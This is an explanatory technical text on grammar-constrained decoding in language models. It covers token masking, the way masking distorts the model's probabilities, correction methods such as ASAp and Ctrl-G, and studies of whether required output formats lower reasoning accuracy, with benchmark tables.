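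A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the system uses these probabilities to pick the next token. Grammar-constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the system picks. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes it as needing no retraining, only access to the probabilities.

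1. A program called an incremental parser reads the text so far. Using the grammar, the formal rules of the format, it lists the tokens that could still lead to a well-formed text.
2. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero. Researchers call this masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token and repeats the process until the text is complete.

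Suppose the next token has to be a whole number written in digits, and the model gives "7" a probability of 0.5, "seven" 0.3 and "8" 0.2. The mask removes "seven", and the probabilities of "7" and "8" rise to 0.5/0.7 and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71 and 0.29.

This is a hard constraint on the form of the text if the model finishes before it reaches its length limit, but it doesn't make the content true or useful. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the typical failure "wrong answer, valid schema", where a schema is the list of required fields and their types. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found an extreme case in *The Format Tax*. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano answered 88.9% of competition mathematics problems correctly in free text, but only 29.5% when a mask forced it to write in XML, another data format. In the answer field, it wrote things like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."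 An older model, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask, so the drop was specific to GPT-5.4 nano.

Newer systems can also enforce some rules about meaning that an ordinary grammar can't, such as never adding a number to a piece of text. *ChopChop* (2025) lets a programmer specify such rules. At each step, it checks whether the text so far can still be completed into a program that follows them. The paper tests two constraints, that a program has no type errors and that it is equivalent to a given program. ChopChop satisfied these constraints more often than an unconstrained model or a mask for syntax alone, with little extra computation.

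How much a constraint helps with code depends on whether it matches what the task requires. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that with a matching constraint, a small model such as Gemma 2 2B gains more than a larger one such as Qwen 2.5 32B. The larger model presumably makes fewer of the mistakes the constraint prevents.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

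The parser checks whether a text can still become valid, but not how likely that is. Suppose a model starts a text with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations are valid after A, while all of them are valid after B.

| First token | Model's probability | Probability of a valid text with this start | Share under masking | Share among the model's valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
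| A | 90% | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |

Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask doesn't change the first choice. If the model picks A, the mask then forces it into one of the rare valid continuations. Valid texts that start with A become 100 times as likely as before, while those that start with B become no more likely. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this as amplifying improbable outputs. The route layer in *Casper* has a similar weakness, because it fixes one tile before it evaluates the next.

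*AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal as preserving the model's ratio of probabilities between any two valid texts. If that is the goal, the last column is the right target. One can reach it by generating complete texts and discarding the invalid ones. This takes about nine attempts per valid text in this example (1/0.109), but nearly every attempt fails when texts are long and grammars are strict.

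In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the distortion in Mixtral 8x7B. They prompted the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that begin with 1. Under masking, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000.

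### Looking ahead

To correct the distortion, a system has to estimate what will happen after each token. Park and colleagues write the correct probability of the next token as

Q(token) ∝ P(token) · c(text so far, token),

where P is the model's own probability and c is the chance that a continuation written by the unconstrained model would be valid. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, so the two tokens get weights of 0.009 and 0.1. Masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1. The exact value of c is a sum over all possible continuations. Such sums already made probabilistic layers expensive, and here a neural network determines every term.

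Park and colleagues estimate c from earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking. After each text, it adds up how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of c accordingly. If every text in the example had just one more token after A or B, the algorithm would need only one sample beginning with A to find that the mask removes 99% of the probability there. The next sample would then begin with A only about 8% of the time. Longer texts take many more samples, but Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values. In tests on generating code and analysing sentence structure, ASAp often produced texts to which the model assigned higher probability than those from masking. This shows that ASAp follows the model more closely, which makes the texts better only if the model assigns higher probability to better texts.

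The repeated sampling is slow. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, could not run ASAp until it converged and stopped it after 100 samples per grammar. They instead train a small model for each grammar on 1,000 texts from the language model. It predicts from the parser's state and the candidate token whether the text will end up valid, and the system multiplies the masked probabilities by this prediction. In the best case, KL divergence from the target distribution, a standard measure of difference, was 113 times lower than under masking alone. *GrammarRL* (2026) changes the language model itself through reinforcement learning, with the mask in place and rewards for complete texts.

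*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, a system that approximates the whole language model with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model for which the sum over continuations is easy to calculate.

1. The hidden Markov model learns to imitate the language model from texts that the language model has written. This happens once, whatever the later rules are.
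2. The user's rule becomes a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the text token by token and keeps track of how much of the rule the text has satisfied.
3. At each step, the system multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate that a text continuing with this token will satisfy the rule.

Ctrl-G's estimate is zero for tokens that make the rule impossible to satisfy, so the constraint is still hard. When sentences had to end with "in the park", a masking tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

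Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on story editing. The system had to continue a story or fill a gap in one. It usually had to include certain phrases, stay within a certain number of words, or both. Human raters who didn't know these rules scored the quality from 1 to 5. Ctrl-G ran on TULU2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The "both" columns give the percentage of texts that obeyed the rules and scored above 3.

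| System | Continuing: quality | rules obeyed, % | both, % | Filling a gap: quality | rules obeyed, % | both, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2 alone | 3.83 | 23 | 21 | 2.71 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57 | 56 | 3.44 | 36 | 24 |
| Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100 | 92 | 3.67 | 100 | 79 |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G but broke the rules in more than 40% of them. Newer models probably follow such instructions much better. The quality scores don't isolate the effect of the rules, because Zhang and colleagues had trained Ctrl-G's language model further on stories, but guaranteeing that the output followed the rules clearly didn't ruin the writing.

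Ctrl-G was also tested as a way to improve reasoning. On 293 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, TULU2 had not used all the numbers in the question. When Ctrl-G forced it to mention them, its accuracy on these problems rose by 3.4 percentage points to 28.3%, so it still got most of them wrong.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

The debate began with a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the paper showed models reason worse when answering in a JSON schema than in free text. dottxt, which develops software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison was unfair to the constrained models. The two sides were partly discussing different things, because asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it with a mask are separate steps.

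Lee and colleagues measured them separately. They asked six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, questions in science, mathematics and logic, and requested the answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They marked an answer correct if its content was right, even if its format was wrong.

| Condition | Right answers, % | Valid format, % |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5 | – |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3 | 55.7 |
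| Format requested and enforced by a mask | 55.7 | 92.2 |

The request alone caused a loss of about four percentage points, and the mask added less than two more. Unaided, the models produced a valid format between 36.1% (SmolLM3 3B) and 77.6% (Qwen3 8B) of the time. Some masked texts were still invalid, probably because they reached the length limit.

A likely reason for the loss is that models write less when they have to use a format. The formatted answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most, with or without a mask. But formatted output doesn't have to harm reasoning, since three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt merely asked for a format.

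Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the grammar allows that answer and the prompt and the reasoning before it are the same with and without the mask. This holds because the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the mask divides each of these by a number no greater than 1.

This is consistent with the work on distortion. If the correct text in the earlier example begins with B, masking leaves its probability the same as in an unconstrained model, so masking does no harm. But correcting the distortion would make that text about nine times as likely.

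The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, which makes masking look much better. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems. For the last two columns, the models reasoned in free text and used JSON only for the final answer.

| Model | All in JSON: no mask | mask | Only the answer in JSON: no mask | mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
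| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 93.9 |

Masking raised Gemma's score by correcting the format of its answers, not by improving its arithmetic. Without the mask, almost none of its outputs met the required format, and Nguyen and colleagues rejected even correct JSON if it was inside a Markdown code block, which many programs would accept. Lee and colleagues scored answers more leniently and found a small loss from masking instead of a large gain. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a right answer in the wrong format is useful, which depends on the software that reads it.

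Both papers favor the same remedy, letting the model reason freely and constraining only the answer. When Lee and colleagues had the models answer in free text and convert the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. They also cite a theoretical reason, a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a grammar with only finitely many possible outputs limits the problems a model can solve if it has no room for intermediate steps.

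Larger and more recent models still make formatting mistakes. In one task, Qwen3.5 27B, released in February 2026, had to join the last letters of eight names. When all of its output had to be in JSON, it followed the format 82.4% of the time without a mask and 93.8% with one. When only the answer had to be in JSON, the figures were 88.7% and 99.9%.

A mask can also include knowledge about the answer. For a four-name version of the task, Nguyen and colleagues required the answer to have exactly four letters. Given "Selina Tasha Jarrod Maddy", one model correctly listed a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". The constraint changed this to "aady". Such rules raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, though a rule about length can't correct a letter the model has misread.

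*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that the mask itself can significantly lower accuracy when the grammar's symbols don't line up with the model's tokens. It proposes a method that enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible with how the model splits text into tokens.

### What the constraint explains

A mask acts after the network has calculated its probabilities, so it doesn't change the network's weights or its internal representations of a given text. The mask therefore doesn't make the network's computation any easier to understand.

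Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that blocked both words and allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Blocking the words didn't remove the concepts behind them. Accuracy fell by six to nine percentage points, to between 76% and 86%, so the models mostly made the same judgement and used another word for it.

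A schema can require a field called "reason", which looks like the readable trace of a symbolic system. Unlike a symbolic layer, though, the field doesn't make the answer depend only on what is written there, and the network can still use anything in the prompt. For example, the model that listed a, a, d and y and then answered "aaday" did not follow its stated reasoning.

### Letting a solver compute the answer

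The dependence does exist if the language model translates the question into a formal program and a separate solver computes the answer from that program alone. The pretrained models in the section on concept bottlenecks supplied the symbols for a fixed program, but here the model writes the rules as well. For example, a user might write: "Only staff may open the safe. Bob is on the staff. May Bob open the safe?" Two possible translations of the first sentence are:

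- may_open(x) → staff(x), meaning that anyone who may open the safe is on the staff
- staff(x) → may_open(x), meaning that anyone on the staff may open the safe

The first formula is correct, and the solver can't determine from it whether Bob may open the safe. From the second, the solver proves that he may. Both formulas would pass any check of syntax or types. In either case the solver's proof faithfully explains the answer, but the second proof relies on a rule that the user never stated. This is the same kind of error as labelling a pedestrian "red light", but here both the question and its translation are text, so a person who reads logic can compare them and find the reversed arrow.

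Masking is more useful here than in ordinary answers, because a solver cannot run a malformed program. Lee and colleagues cite work by Raspanti and colleagues (2025) in which grammar constraints made language models better at translating text into logic. But a syntax error also shows the user that something went wrong. Masking removes this signal, because the program always has correct syntax, even if the model assigned it a very low probability.

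Checking programs against examples of the intended result can catch some of the remaining errors. In one task used by Park and colleagues, a program has to turn "JanKotas" into "J.K." and convert three other names the same way. The grammar allows a program that returns the name unchanged, but that program fails all four examples. A program that passes them could still fail on other names.

Even very simple translations fail at a measurable rate. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3 32B read the finished reasoning of a smaller model and only had to copy out the four-letter answer. Enforcing the answer's format and length raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the smaller model. So in at least that share of cases, the unconstrained copy was wrong where the constrained one was right. The losses can be much larger with an unfamiliar format. Qwen3 8B solved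 63.1% of the logic puzzles of Lee and colleagues in free text. When it converted its answers to LaTeX with only the grammar as a guide, accuracy fell to 26.8%, and a mask raised it only to 36.2%. Adding examples to the prompt removed the loss. Translating a whole question into logic is harder than converting a finished answer, so its error rate could well be higher.

Marra and colleagues point to systems such as AlphaProof, in which a neural network searches for mathematical proofs and a proof checker verifies them. The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to make sure that this statement expresses the intended theorem. The statement may be only a few lines long, so a mathematician can often check it even when the proof is too long to read.
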